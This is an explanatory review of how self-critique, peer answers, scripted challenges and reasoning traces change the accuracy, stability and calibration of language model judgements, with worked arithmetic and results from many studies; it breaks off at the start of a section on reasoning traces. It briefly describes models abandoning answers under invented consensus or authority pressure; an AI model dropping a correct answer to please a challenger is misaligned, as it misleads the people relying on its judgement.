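# How reflection, self-critique and peer review affect the reliability of language model judgements

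## What is being elicited and how reliability is measured

A large language model is a program, trained on a very large body of text, that writes replies to text from a user. These models now answer exam questions, grade essays, screen online content and estimate probabilities, and people act on the results. Each result is a judgement, which means an answer, verdict, score or probability that a model gives in response to a question.

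A language model's judgement depends on both the question and how it is asked. A model usually picks each token (a word or piece of a word) partly by chance, so the same request can produce different answers. An instruction to reason first, a criticism of the first answer or another model's opinion can also change the answer. The procedure that produces a judgement is called its elicitation condition. Developers vary this condition because they expect some conditions to produce more reliable answers than others. But "reliable" has several meanings here, and a good result on one is weak evidence about the others.

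### One question, five conditions

Suppose a full tank holds 240 litres of water, then loses a quarter of it on Monday and a third of the remainder on Tuesday. The tank now holds 120 litres, but a hasty solver who takes the third from the original 240 gets 100. The right answer is the ground truth, meaning the independent standard for scoring a judgement. In other studies the ground truth is an expert's label, a proof checker's result or a later event.

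In the simplest condition, researchers ask the model for the number immediately. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) uses a typical prompt, which describes the model as a "precise short-answer engine" and limits its answer to the exact word or number.

Next, the model can work before it answers. A reasoning model, trained to write a long chain of intermediate steps first, would compute 180 litres for Monday and then take a third of that. The user usually caps the length of this intermediate text with a thinking budget, which can cut the reasoning short. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, gave Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus 1,024 tokens for each of 1,319 school mathematics problems. The model hit the limit before it had finished on 650 of them, so about half of the "answers after thinking" came from incomplete reasoning.

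Under self-critique, a model answers, criticises its own answer and then gives a final one. Researchers call this intrinsic self-correction when the model receives no outside feedback. The critic prompt in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* includes the question and the proposed answer. It instructs the model not to assume that the answer is right or wrong, to flag an error only if it can identify a specific mistake, and not to write a new answer yet.

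The fourth condition is a challenge. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, uses four kinds of scripted challenge: mild doubt, a counterargument, an appeal to expert authority, and an invented consensus. For the tank, the invented consensus might be a message that three independent reviewers all got 100.

Finally, the model can see its peers' answers. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, had five copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o answer separately, then showed each copy the other four answers, with or without their reasoning. Unlike thinking and self-critique, a challenge or a peer's answer introduces information from outside the model, which may be false.

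Most of these protocols have human precedents. Vul and Pashler (2008) and Herzog and Hertwig (2009) studied what psychologists call the crowd within, where the average of two estimates from the same person can be closer to the truth than a single guess. Herzog and Hertwig had people assume that their first estimate was wrong before they made the second, which is close to a self-critique prompt. Asch (1956), the standard reference on groups, found that people sometimes gave plainly wrong answers to an easy visual question after hearing a unanimous wrong majority. Deutsch and Gerard (1955) separated two reasons for following a group, the wish to fit in and the belief that the others know something. The analogy with models is loose. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, points out that five estimates in one reply are not separate guesses,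 because the model generates each one with the earlier ones in its context. In one of Jhang's experiments, asking for a weight beside each estimate raised the average error on probability problems with known answers by 2.75 percentage points, compared with asking for the estimates alone.

### Accuracy, stability and discrimination

Suppose a model answers 100 to the tank problem, then 120 after a critique. A change of answer between two askings of the same question is called a flip, and this one is an improvement. Over many questions, a condition can change three separate things: how many answers are right (accuracy), how often the model gives the same judgement when asked again or asked differently (stability), and how well a signal such as the model's stated confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones (discrimination).

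A model can be stable but inaccurate, for example if it answers 100 every time and the right answer is never 100. Stability is still worth measuring, partly because it doesn't require an answer key. For moral verdicts, where nobody can supply one, stability may be all we can measure. Interpreting it requires a baseline for how often verdicts change when the judge is given no relevant new information. *Jagged Judges* measures this baseline for model judges, which are language models that grade or classify text, by repeating the identical request, adding a random string of 64 characters to the instructions, and swapping the order of two arguments. None of these carries any information about the right verdict, yet the nine judges changed between 2% and 9% of their verdicts. If a challenge flips 8% of verdicts, that is therefore little evidence that the challenge itself had an effect.

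Apparent stability can also come from the scoring script. Zhang had a small open model, OLMo-3-7B, review its answers to the 1,319 mathematics problems and reply KEEP or CHANGE. No answer went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The model had clearly written KEEP 869 times, and the script had filled in KEEP by default in another 432 cases.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google benchmark, measures the gap between being right once and being right every time. It has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four, each a seed question with three close variants. The ordinary score is the share of questions a model gets right on a single try. The strict score counts a family only if the model answers all four questions correctly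 on four tries each, 16 right answers in all.

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try and averaged 85.8% on the strict score. All five could solve every family at least once. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the leader, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, fell from 97.8% on a single try to 92.4% on the strict score, and that the weakest of the 18 models had a strict score of 18.6%.

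If Astra, the leading model, had an independent 97.8% chance of getting each of the 16 answers in a family right, it would clear only about 70% of the families (0.978 to the sixteenth power). It cleared 92.4%, so its mistakes must be concentrated in a few families. It answers most questions very consistently but repeatedly gets a few wrong. Methods that repeat a question to find errors work best on intermittent mistakes and can miss those that recur every time.

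Kelly and colleagues kept a seed question only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four tries. This makes the set harder for models than a random sample of everyday questions, so the scores do not describe easy questions in general. People also miss some seed questions. Faisal gives their average score as 90.8% on a single attempt.

### The arithmetic of correction and corruption

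When a second pass changes answers, some wrong ones become right and some right ones become wrong. Accuracy before and after shows only the difference between the two. The full account needs three numbers:

- *a*, the accuracy at the start
- *f*, the correction rate: the share of initially wrong answers that become right
- *b*, the corruption rate: the share of initially right answers that become wrong

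Of the answers that were right, a fraction 1 − *b* survive, which contributes *a*(1 − *b*) to the new accuracy. Of the answers that were wrong, which make up 1 − *a* of the total, a fraction *f* become right. So

new accuracy = *a*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *a*)*f*

Subtracting *a* gives the change, (1 − *a*)*f* − *ab*. When some right answers are lost, this is positive only if

*f* / *b* > *a* / (1 − *a*)

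At 80% accuracy the right-hand side is 0.8/0.2, or 4. There are four times as many right answers as wrong ones, so accuracy rises only if a wrong answer is more than four times as likely to be fixed as a right answer is to be broken. If 80 of 100 answers are right, a critique that fixes 30% of the wrong ones and breaks 5% of the right ones gains 6 and loses 4, which raises accuracy to 82%. If it breaks 10% of the right ones instead, it loses 8 and accuracy falls to 78%, even though a wrong answer is still three times as likely to be fixed as a right answer is to be broken.

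The same two rates can help one model and harm another. Here are the results for a correction rate of 30% and a corruption rate of 10%:

| Right at the start, of 100 | Corrected | Corrupted | Right afterwards | Ratio *f*/*b* needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 12 | 6 | 66 | 1.5 |
| 80 | 6 | 8 | 78 | 4 |
| 90 | 3 | 9 | 84 | 9 |

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, derived the formula for self-correction, using the share of right answers that survive instead of the share lost. Liu and Meng, in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, use the inequality as a stopping rule, requesting another round of revision only while it holds. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, gives the most general treatment, applying the inequality to any extra model call and noting how much harder it is to satisfy at high accuracy. At 95% accuracy, the correction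 rate must be more than 19 times the corruption rate, so if the corruption rate exceeds 1 in 19, even correcting every wrong answer can't make up the loss.

One of Reitich's experiments shows how much the net figure can hide. Two small open models, Llama 3.2 and Mistral, each solved 500 arithmetic problems, then solved them again with the other's worked solutions in view. With Mistral's solutions, Llama corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers but changed 114 of its 419 right answers to wrong ones, and its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. With Llama's solutions, Mistral corrected 263 of its 327 wrong answers and lost 10 of its 173 right ones, and its accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%. The models' different starting accuracies explain only part of the contrast. Llama was also far more likely to lose a right answer (27% against 6%), presumably because the solutions it saw were so often wrong.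 The rates of correction and loss depend on what a model is asked to do and the material it is given, as well as on the model itself.

Correction rates also vary with the model's ability. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) compares three models and finds that the most accurate, which got 94% of answers right at the start, corrected 16.7% of its errors, against 26.8% and 29.1% for the other two. Three models are thin evidence, but the pattern makes sense because the mistakes a strong model still makes tend to be the hard ones. If that holds generally, a high starting accuracy raises the bar for self-correction and also lowers the correction rate.

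Researchers can do this accounting only if they record each answer before and after critique. Reitich gives the example of an earlier test in which GPT-4's score fell from 191 to 183 out of 200 after self-critique. Based on those totals alone, the model could have corrupted 8 correct answers and corrected none, or it could have corrected all 9 of its mistakes and corrupted 17 correct answers.

### Measuring what confidence is worth

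A user who cannot check every answer needs some signal of the model's confidence to decide which ones to check. *Jagged Judges* lists three ways to get one. The simplest is to ask the model how sure it is, from 0 to 100%, though models tend to overstate their confidence. The second is to ask the same question many times and count how often the same answer comes back, which takes much more computation. The third is to read the probability that the model assigned to the first token of its verdict, but many commercial services no longer provide this probability, and it is less informative when the model has reasoned at length beforehand.

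Whatever its origin, the confidence signal can be good in two ways. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right. In a well-calibrated model, about 80% of the answers given at 80% confidence are correct. Discrimination measures only whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. A model that gets 80 questions out of 100 right and attaches 80% confidence to every answer has perfect calibration but no discrimination. If it instead attached 99% to each right answer and 98% to each wrong one, it would have perfect discrimination, but its confidence would be far too high on every wrong answer.

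Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures the first of these. Sort the answers into groups (bins) by stated confidence, take the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share right, and average the gaps in proportion to the size of the bins:

ECE = Σ (*n*ₖ / *N*) × |share right in bin *k* − average confidence in bin *k*|

where *n*ₖ is the number of answers in bin *k* and *N* the total. Zero is best. The result depends somewhat on where the analyst draws the bins.

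The Brier score is the average squared distance between confidence and outcome:

Brier score = (1 / *N*) Σ (*p*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)²

Here *p*ᵢ is the confidence in answer *i*, between 0 and 1, and *y*ᵢ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better, and giving 50% confidence every time scores 0.25. Poor calibration and poor discrimination both raise the score, so it is a fair overall measure but doesn't show which of the two is responsible.

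The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures only discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half.

AUROC = (pairs in which the right answer ranks higher + ½ × tied pairs) / all right–wrong pairs

An AUROC of 1 is a perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Studies of elicitation often report more than one of these measures. *CritiCal* (2025), for example, tracks both ECE and AUROC through repeated rounds of self-critique.

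A condition can raise accuracy while making confidence less informative. In the invented example below, a model answers 100 questions and labels each answer "sure" or "unsure", before and after a second pass. For the ECE and Brier score, "sure" counts as 90% confidence and "unsure" as 50%.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 60 | 70 |
| "Sure" and right | 48 | 68 |
| "Sure" and wrong | 10 | 26 |
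| "Unsure" and right | 12 | 2 |
| "Unsure" and wrong | 30 | 4 |
| Share right among "sure" answers | 83% | 72% |
| AUROC | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| ECE | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| Brier score | 0.19 | 0.23 |

The AUROC before the second pass is 0.775. Pairing each of the 60 right answers with each of the 40 wrong ones gives 2,400 pairs. In 48 × 30 = 1,440 of them, the right answer is "sure" and the wrong one "unsure". Another 840 are ties, which count as half each and add 420, for a total of 1,860 out of 2,400.

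Whether the second pass is worthwhile depends on whether someone will check the "unsure" answers by hand. Ten more answers are right after the second pass, which helps anyone who accepts the answers unchecked. But more errors get past someone who checks the "unsure" ones. Before the second pass, that person would review 42 answers and catch 30 of the 40 errors, missing 10. Afterwards, they would review only 6 answers and catch 4 of the 30 remaining errors, missing 26.

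### What a fair comparison needs

Suppose that a model's accuracy on 100 questions rises from 80% to 83% after self-critique, with 7 corrections and 4 corruptions. Some answers would have changed without the critique, because the model's replies vary by chance or because a second request can suggest that the first answer was wrong. A re-asking control measures these changes by giving the model the question again, with its earlier answer in view but without the critique, challenge or peer material under test. If the control yields 6 corrections and 4 corruptions, re-asking alone adds 2 correct answers, and the critique itself accounts for only 1 of the 3 gained.

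When Hao and colleagues asked GPT-4o to reconsider questions on which its copies had disagreed, without showing it the peers' answers, 37% of its answers changed. They run three conditions in parallel from the same first answer: the model reconsiders alone, sees the peers' answers, or sees the peers' answers with reasoning. They attribute a change to the peers' answers only if the model kept its first answer when reconsidering alone but switched to a peer's answer when shown the peers' answers.

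The control also has to match in wording, since an instruction to reconsider changed nearly twice as many answers as a neutral request to answer again. A single control call does not remove all the noise, because an answer with a one-in-five chance of flipping will usually look stable in one trial and may then flip by chance in the next. Requiring the new answer to match a peer's removes some of these accidental flips, but on a multiple-choice question a random change can easily match a peer's answer.

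Tests that revise only wrong answers need careful interpretation, because random changes can only leave the score the same or raise it. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) calculates the chance baseline for one such test, in which models were told that their answer to a four-choice question was wrong. A model that rules out its first choice and guesses among the other three will be right 33.3% of the time, so a correction rate of 35% would be almost no evidence that the model understood its mistake.

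A fair comparison also holds cost equal. Drafting, critiquing and revising an answer takes at least three calls to the model, and the same money could buy three independent answers, from which the most common is chosen. This majority vote is the standard baseline. If a model has a 70% chance of getting a question right on each independent try, a vote over three answers is right 78% of the time and a vote over five is right 84% of the time. Voting lowers accuracy when the model's most likely answer is wrong, and it changes nothing when every try gives the same answer.

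Hao and colleagues report token use along with accuracy for 4,900 exam-style multiple-choice questions. A single GPT-4o answer was right 75.1% of the time and used 700 tokens. A vote over five answers used 3,500 tokens and raised accuracy only to 76.2%. Because the model was set to pick its most probable next token each time, the five copies agreed on nearly four-fifths of the questions, which left little room for voting to improve accuracy. When each copy also reconsidered, on its own, the questions on which the copies had disagreed, the vote's accuracy rose to 77.35%, using 4,469 tokens. When the copies instead read one another's answers and reasoning, accuracy was also 77.35%, but they used 7,019 tokens.

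That exchange of reasoning appears to add 2.2 points over a single answer, but it does no better than the re-asking control while using 57% more text. The full exchange used about ten times as many tokens as one answer, so a vote over ten answers would be a fairer comparison for token use.

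## Asking a model to criticise and revise its own answer

In self-critique, a model usually answers, critiques its answer and then revises it in three separate steps. In a two-step version, the model answers, then checks that answer and gives a final one in the same reply. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls this direct refinement.

Researchers expected self-critique to work without outside information because they assumed that recognising a mistake is easier than avoiding one. This is true of only some tasks. Most people can check a completed sudoku quickly, even one they couldn't have solved. But the natural way to check the tank problem is to solve it again, and a model that misread it the first time may well misread it again.

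### Early methods

Self-Refine, a method published by Madaan and colleagues in 2023, raised hopes for self-critique. A single model writes a draft, critiques it and rewrites it, usually for several rounds. Three rounds take seven calls to the model, one for the draft and two for each round of critique and rewriting. They reported gains in mathematics, coding and dialogue. On a task that involves writing text with a set of required words, the score rose from 44 to 67.

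Chain-of-Verification, by Dhuliawala and colleagues, replaces the free-form critique with questions. The model drafts an answer, writes questions to test its facts, answers those questions and revises the draft. The method suits requests for lists, such as politicians born in New York, because the model can check the names one at a time, and checking where one person was born is easier than producing a list with no mistakes.

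### Results without the answer key

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested the three-step version on question sets where others had reported large gains: GSM8K (school mathematics problems), CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday life) and HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts). The earlier experiments, by Kim and colleagues and by Shinn and colleagues, had used the correct answer to decide when to stop. The procedure ended once the model's answer was right, so the model never had a chance to change a right answer to a wrong one.

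Huang and colleagues ran up to two rounds of revision with and without this help. The table shows the percentage of right answers.

| Model and test | First answer | Revised, stopping once right | Revised, no answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
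| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

Stopping revision once the answer is right prevents the model from changing a right answer to a wrong one, but it also gives the model extra guesses. CommonSenseQA has five options per question. After a wrong first answer, a program that guessed at random among the options not yet rejected would find the right one within two more tries half the time. This would raise GPT-3.5's score from 75.8% to about 88% without any critique, which accounts for most of the reported gain to 89.7%.

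Without the answer key, every score in the table fell. Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4 on at most 200 questions per set, so a fall from 82% to 80% could easily be chance, but the fall from 75.8% to 41.8% is too large to explain that way. GPT-3.5 kept about three-quarters of its GSM8K answers, and when it changed one, it was more likely to make a right answer wrong than to correct a wrong one. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models could not judge whether their own reasoning was correct. They suggest that scores fell most on CommonSenseQA because its wrong options all look somewhat relevant, so asking the model to find problems can push it towards another plausible option.

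Huang and colleagues tried three wordings of the request on Llama 2 and GPT-4-Turbo. None raised accuracy above that of the first answers, but the wording affected how much accuracy fell. On a sample of GSM8K, Llama 2 started at 62%. After one round of revision, it scored 43.5% when told that its answer could be correct or incorrect and asked to report serious problems, but 58% when asked to verify the answer and explain.

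"Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet" also reports a flaw in Self-Refine's test of writing text that includes required words. The original first prompt gave less complete instructions than the prompts for the later steps. In a rerun with the original prompts, the score rose from 53.0 to 61.1 over seven calls. With the fuller instructions in the first prompt, a single call scored 81.8, and adding self-correction lowered that to 75.1.

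Kamoi and colleagues found similar problems across the literature up to May 2024. Some experiments used the correct answer during revision. Others exaggerated the benefit of revision by giving the model a poor first prompt or letting it search the web only when revising. In research on removing harmful content, the first prompt often did not ask for a harmless reply. They conclude that no major study had shown a prompted model correcting its own best answers on general tasks. The exceptions are tasks where checking is much easier than answering, such as the lists in Chain-of-Verification, and models with reliable outside feedback or extensive training in correction. In their view, the obstacle is producing the critique, since models can usually repair an answer when told accurately what is wrong with it.

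Revision can improve an answer even when the model can't tell which version is better. In *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2024) had Mistral-7B revise its text to make it less toxic, then showed it two versions from the same series of revisions and asked which was less toxic. The model picked correctly less often than its revisions had succeeded in reducing toxicity. An instruction to be less toxic can therefore change what a model writes without helping it recognise its mistakes.

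### Five newer models on six tests

Huang and colleagues used models from 2023. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (June 2026), Stav and colleagues tested five newer models and chose tasks where they thought a second pass might work.

The tests were:

- SAT (Boolean satisfiability), 234 logic problems that ask for a set of true and false values satisfying a list of conditions
- BBEH (BIG-Bench Extra Hard), about 900 difficult reasoning questions, 400 of them multiple-choice
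- HLE (Humanity's Last Exam), 200 multiple-choice questions at expert level
- the word games Wordle, Hangman and Codenames

Stav and colleagues used the two-step version for SAT and the games, and the three-step version for BBEH and HLE. The table gives the percentage of right answers before and after revision.

| | Mistral Large | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.1 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Gemini Pro |
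|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | 34.6 → 65.0 | 75.6 → 93.6 | 78.6 → 92.7 | 60.7 → 82.9 | 97.0 → 100 |
| BBEH, open answers | 17.0 → 25.7 | 28.8 → 31.9 | 35.3 → 47.0 | 38.2 → 43.4 | 80.9 → 82.3 |
| BBEH, multiple choice | 27.8 → 26.5 | 35.0 → 34.5 | 39.0 → 42.8 | 42.0 → 47.8 | 84.0 → 85.1 |
| HLE, multiple choice | 9.5 → 12.5 | 11.0 → 13.5 | 13.5 → 20.0 | 16.5 → 23.5 | 34.2 → 35.4 |

Accuracy rose in 18 of the 20 comparisons, a very different picture from the one in 2023. (The "Gemini Pro" column combines two models. Google withdrew Gemini 3 Pro Preview during the study, and Stav and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro for HLE, Wordle and Hangman.)

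They also report how many answers went from wrong to right and from right to wrong, which makes it possible to calculate the correction and corruption rates. Here are four of the cases:

| | Mistral, SAT | Haiku, BBEH choice | Haiku, HLE | Gemini Pro, BBEH choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong → right (% of all) | 32.5 | 12.75 | 11.0 | 4.0 |
| Right → wrong | 2.1 | 13.25 | 8.5 | 2.9 |
| Right both times | 32.5 | 21.75 | 2.5 | 81.1 |
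| Wrong both times | 32.9 | 52.25 | 78.0 | 12.0 |
| Correction rate | 50% | 20% | 12% | 25% |
| Corruption rate | 6% | 38% | 77% | 3.5% |
| Correction ÷ corruption | 8.2 | 0.52 | 0.16 | 7.2 |
| Ratio needed to break even | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.12 | 5.3 |

Mistral on SAT and Haiku on multiple-choice BBEH can be compared directly because both started at about 35%, so each needed a correction rate a little over half its corruption rate to break even. Mistral exceeded that threshold many times over and gained 30 points, while Haiku fell just short and lost half a point. More than a quarter of Haiku's answers switched between right and wrong, but the losses only slightly outnumbered the gains.

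Mistral changed fewer right answers to wrong ones, which accounts for about 11 points of the difference between the two cases. It also corrected more wrong answers, which accounts for about 20 points.

The HLE figures are much weaker evidence for self-critique than the rise in accuracy suggests. Haiku started with only 11% right and lost over three-quarters of those answers. It still finished ahead because it had so many wrong answers that could become right by chance. Correcting 12% of wrong answers is about what guessing among eight options would achieve. Mistral and DeepSeek each lost 63% of their right answers on HLE, and Flash Lite lost about half. These models were mostly replacing one doubtful answer with another.

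### Why checkable answers help

One of the SAT problems has 19 variables and 40 conditions. Each condition is a short list, such as "x17 is true or x18 is false", and holds if at least one item on the list holds. The 19 variables can be set to true or false in 524,288 ways, so finding an assignment that works can take a lot of searching. Checking a proposed assignment takes only one pass through the 40 conditions. The revision prompt tells the model to check the conditions one at a time and to change the assignment only if it finds an error.

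A correct SAT assignment passes every condition, so a model has reason to abandon it only if it misreads one. If the assignment is wrong, the failed condition shows the model where to start the repair. A multiple-choice question about an obscure fact offers neither advantage, because the model has to judge its answer with the same knowledge that produced it. Across the five models, revision turned a right SAT answer wrong on at most 2.1% of all problems, compared with up to 13.25% on BBEH and HLE.

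Revision is also less risky on SAT problems because many have several valid assignments. A model can needlessly change a right answer and still be right, whereas any change to a right multiple-choice answer makes it wrong.

Revision doesn't always help, even when an answer is easy to check. When a model had to write a text containing required words, which is simple to verify, revision lowered the score once Huang and colleagues had improved the first prompt.

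To see whether the pattern held within a single benchmark, Stav and colleagues compared the 23 kinds of task in BBEH. Two model judges, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, scored each kind from 1 to 100 for how easily someone could verify an answer and how much reasoning the task required. The average gain across the five models had a Spearman's rank correlation of 0.65 with verifiability and 0.54 with reasoning, where 1 means two rankings match perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated.

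These are fairly strong correlations for 23 data points, though there are many exceptions. Logic-grid puzzles gained the most, 16.2 points, despite a verifiability score of only 36. A task involving sequences of brackets had the highest verifiability score, 83, but gained 3.1 points. Film recommendation, which scored very low on both scales, lost 4.3 points. The correlation with verifiability ranged from 0.68 for Haiku to 0.13 for Gemini Pro, and was not statistically significant for two of the five models.

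The two judges' scores correlated at 0.86 on verifiability and 0.97 on reasoning. The scores are therefore repeatable, but two language models could easily make the same mistakes about which tasks are easy to check. Human ratings, or a direct measure of how often each model catches a planted error, would be better evidence. Stav and colleagues treat this analysis as indicative. They did rule out the possibility that the judges' scores simply reflected the models' starting accuracy, which had almost no correlation with the gain (0.05).

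### Revising too much, and having little left to fix

In the study's version of Codenames, the model sees three target words and three decoys, and gives a one-word clue that should lead another player to the targets. It gains a point for each target that player picks and loses a point for each decoy. During revision, Haiku replaced its clue in 98.7% of cases, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89.

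Stav and colleagues attribute the drop to over-revision and suggest that very high revision rates can serve as a warning sign. But Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's score rose from 1.20 to 1.29 even though it replaced 85% of its clues. Clues have no answer key, and a new one may be just as good as the old one, so frequent revision does no harm if the replacements are good. Whether revision helps therefore has to be measured separately from how often it happens.

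Gemini Pro, the strongest model, gained least. It improved on every test, but by only 1 to 3 points on the four in the table. Part of the reason is that, at 84% accuracy, its correction rate had to be more than five times its corruption rate for its score to rise, and the actual ratio was about seven. It also had few mistakes left to correct on SAT and BBEH.

That explanation doesn't work for HLE, where nearly two-thirds of Gemini Pro's first answers were wrong and revision added only 1.2 points. Stav and colleagues mention that such models may already correct themselves while reasoning towards the first answer, so prompting them to reconsider would repeat work they have already done. Alternatively, the model may lack the knowledge to answer the remaining questions, in which case looking again would not help.

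### Whether the critique is responsible

Stav and colleagues found that revised answers were better than first answers. They did not compare revision with simply asking the model again, or with a vote among several answers using the same amount of compute, so part of the improvement could come from something other than self-critique.

The prompts are one possible cause. The first BBEH prompt asks only for a short answer, while the revision prompt says that the model "may think step by step". Stav and colleagues checked that their revision prompts added no new facts about the task, but allowing a model to reason can make a large difference on hard problems. That would also produce the correlation they found with reasoning intensity, since the tasks that need the most reasoning would benefit most. Both HLE prompts ask for step-by-step reasoning, so that comparison is fairer in this respect.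 The gains on HLE were between 1.2 and 7 points, and were statistically significant only for DeepSeek and Flash Lite.

Revision can also raise a model's score by producing an answer that the scoring program can read. *The Calibration Floor* (Chen, Qu and Wang, 2026) studied this effect. If a model works out the right answer but runs out of space before stating it, the program marks the reply wrong. A revised reply that states the answer raises the score, even though the model's answer hasn't changed.

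On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, revision appeared to raise the accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, by 14.5 points. Only 0.8 points came from questions where the scoring program could read the model's answer both before and after revision. The rest came from questions where it could read only one of the two answers. Some of that gain could still reflect genuine corrections, so Chen and colleagues kept the text the model had already written, before and after revision, and forced it to end each reply with an option letter. The gain fell to 5.3 points.

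The test that needed the least compute added the words "Therefore, my final answer is" to the model's unfinished reply and let the model continue. With a 4-billion-parameter model, this produced the right answer on 63.5% of the GSM8K problems whose first replies were unreadable, compared with 19.2% for two rounds of revision. In a smaller experiment with two much larger models, Tencent's Hy3 and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Ultra, revision raised the score by as much as 27.5 points. But in all five comparisons, the net gain was zero on questions where both the first and revised answers were readable.

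Stav and colleagues don't report how many first answers their program failed to read. Their SAT revision prompt asks whether the assignment covers every variable, so some of the corrections may have completed unfinished answers. This probably doesn't explain all of the SAT gains, since the logical check gives the model a direct way to find errors, but their figures can't separate completed answers from corrected errors.

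Zhang's study of 29 open models is the broadest follow-up, and its results are less favourable. Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task. The results were worst on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, where 20 of 28 models lost accuracy. Zhang also had 11 models revise the same first BoolQ answers under five prompts. Average accuracy fell with all five, though it fell least with a neutral request to double-check. Prompts that pushed harder for a change introduced more errors than they corrected.

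Some of Zhang's largest gains are hard to interpret because the models' first scores were strangely low. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 17.4% to 43.0% on GSM8K, and Qwen2.5-7B scored only 21.7% on its first answers. Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, got about 90% from the same Qwen model on 150 GSM8K problems when it wrote out its reasoning. When first answers are as poor as Zhang's, a second attempt could easily raise the score even if the model had no insight into what went wrong.

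Revision also raised Qwen3-Coder-30B's score from 56.1% to 83.7% on Corr2Cause, a yes-or-no test of whether a causal claim follows from a set of correlations. Three other models scored exactly 84.77% on their first answers, which is probably the score for answering "no" every time. Revision may therefore have made Qwen3-Coder-30B answer "no" more often without improving its causal reasoning.

Mirzaei made the equal-compute comparison missing from Stav and colleagues' work, though with smaller models and only on mathematics. The experiment used three Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and 150 problems from each of two tests. Mirzaei ran Self-Refine for three rounds and compared it with a vote over independent answers that used the same total number of generated tokens. Self-Refine scored 3.6 to 6.3 points below the vote in all six comparisons. Three of the differences were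 statistically significant after correction for the number of methods tested.

In five of the six comparisons, Self-Refine had exactly the same accuracy as a single answer with written reasoning. The 7-billion-parameter model solved 88.7% of the GSM8K problems with both methods, but Self-Refine used 1,374 tokens per problem, compared with 291 for the single answer. Taking a vote among several answers, with the same number of tokens as Self-Refine, raised accuracy to 92.3%.

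Mirzaei also tested whether the models could recognise a right answer among their own attempts. Each model wrote eight solutions and then chose the best one. Taking the most common of the eight answers did better every time, by as much as 17.3 points for the 3-billion-parameter model. At 7 billion parameters the gap was only 1 to 2 points and could have been due to chance. The larger model mostly closed the gap by agreeing with the majority more often. When its choice differed from the majority answer and only one of them was right, the model's choice was right in 20% of cases on GSM8K and 33% on the harder test.

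*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) similarly found that, given the same budget, small models did better at programming when they made fresh attempts than when they repaired their earlier code. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) provides some evidence in the other direction. It compared revision with and without a separate critique, and the critique helped in most settings. With it, Qwen2.5-1.5B rose from 55.6% to 58.0% on a set of 500 mathematics problems and from 0% to 6.67% on a competition with 30 problems. The second gain is only two problems, so it is weak evidence. Still, the results suggest that revision can work better with a separate critique than without one, even if neither is the best use of the tokens.

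None of these experiments tested the leading commercial models of late 2026. Mirzaei's result also can't transfer directly to every task, because voting requires answers that can match. Voting is no use for essays and works poorly for SAT, where two correct assignments may differ. However, a short program can check each SAT assignment almost instantly and without mistakes, so a practical alternative to self-critique would be to generate several assignments independently and keep any that passes. Stav and colleagues' results show that models can use an easy check to improve their answers, but not that self-critique works better than this alternative.

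## What reflection changes inside a reasoning model's trace

Reasoning models check their own work unprompted. Given the tank problem, such a model might work out 120 litres, write "Wait, let me check that", redo the sums, get 120 again and then reply. The text before the reply is the model's reasoning trace, and it often states an answer several times. Researchers can cut the trace at each of these candidate answers to see what the reflection between them changed.

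Cutting the trace this way separates the claim that thinking before the first answer helps from the claim that reflecting after it helps. A model that does both usually scores well, but the score alone isn't enough to tell which of them is responsible.

### Cutting traces at each answer

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, studied eight open reasoning models with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. Each model wrote 3,427 traces on problems from five mathematics benchmarks. Another language model read the traces line by line and listed every line that stated an answer, without judging whether the answer was right. A program then compared these answers with the answer key. Human reviewers checked 426 of the extracted answers and accepted 94%.

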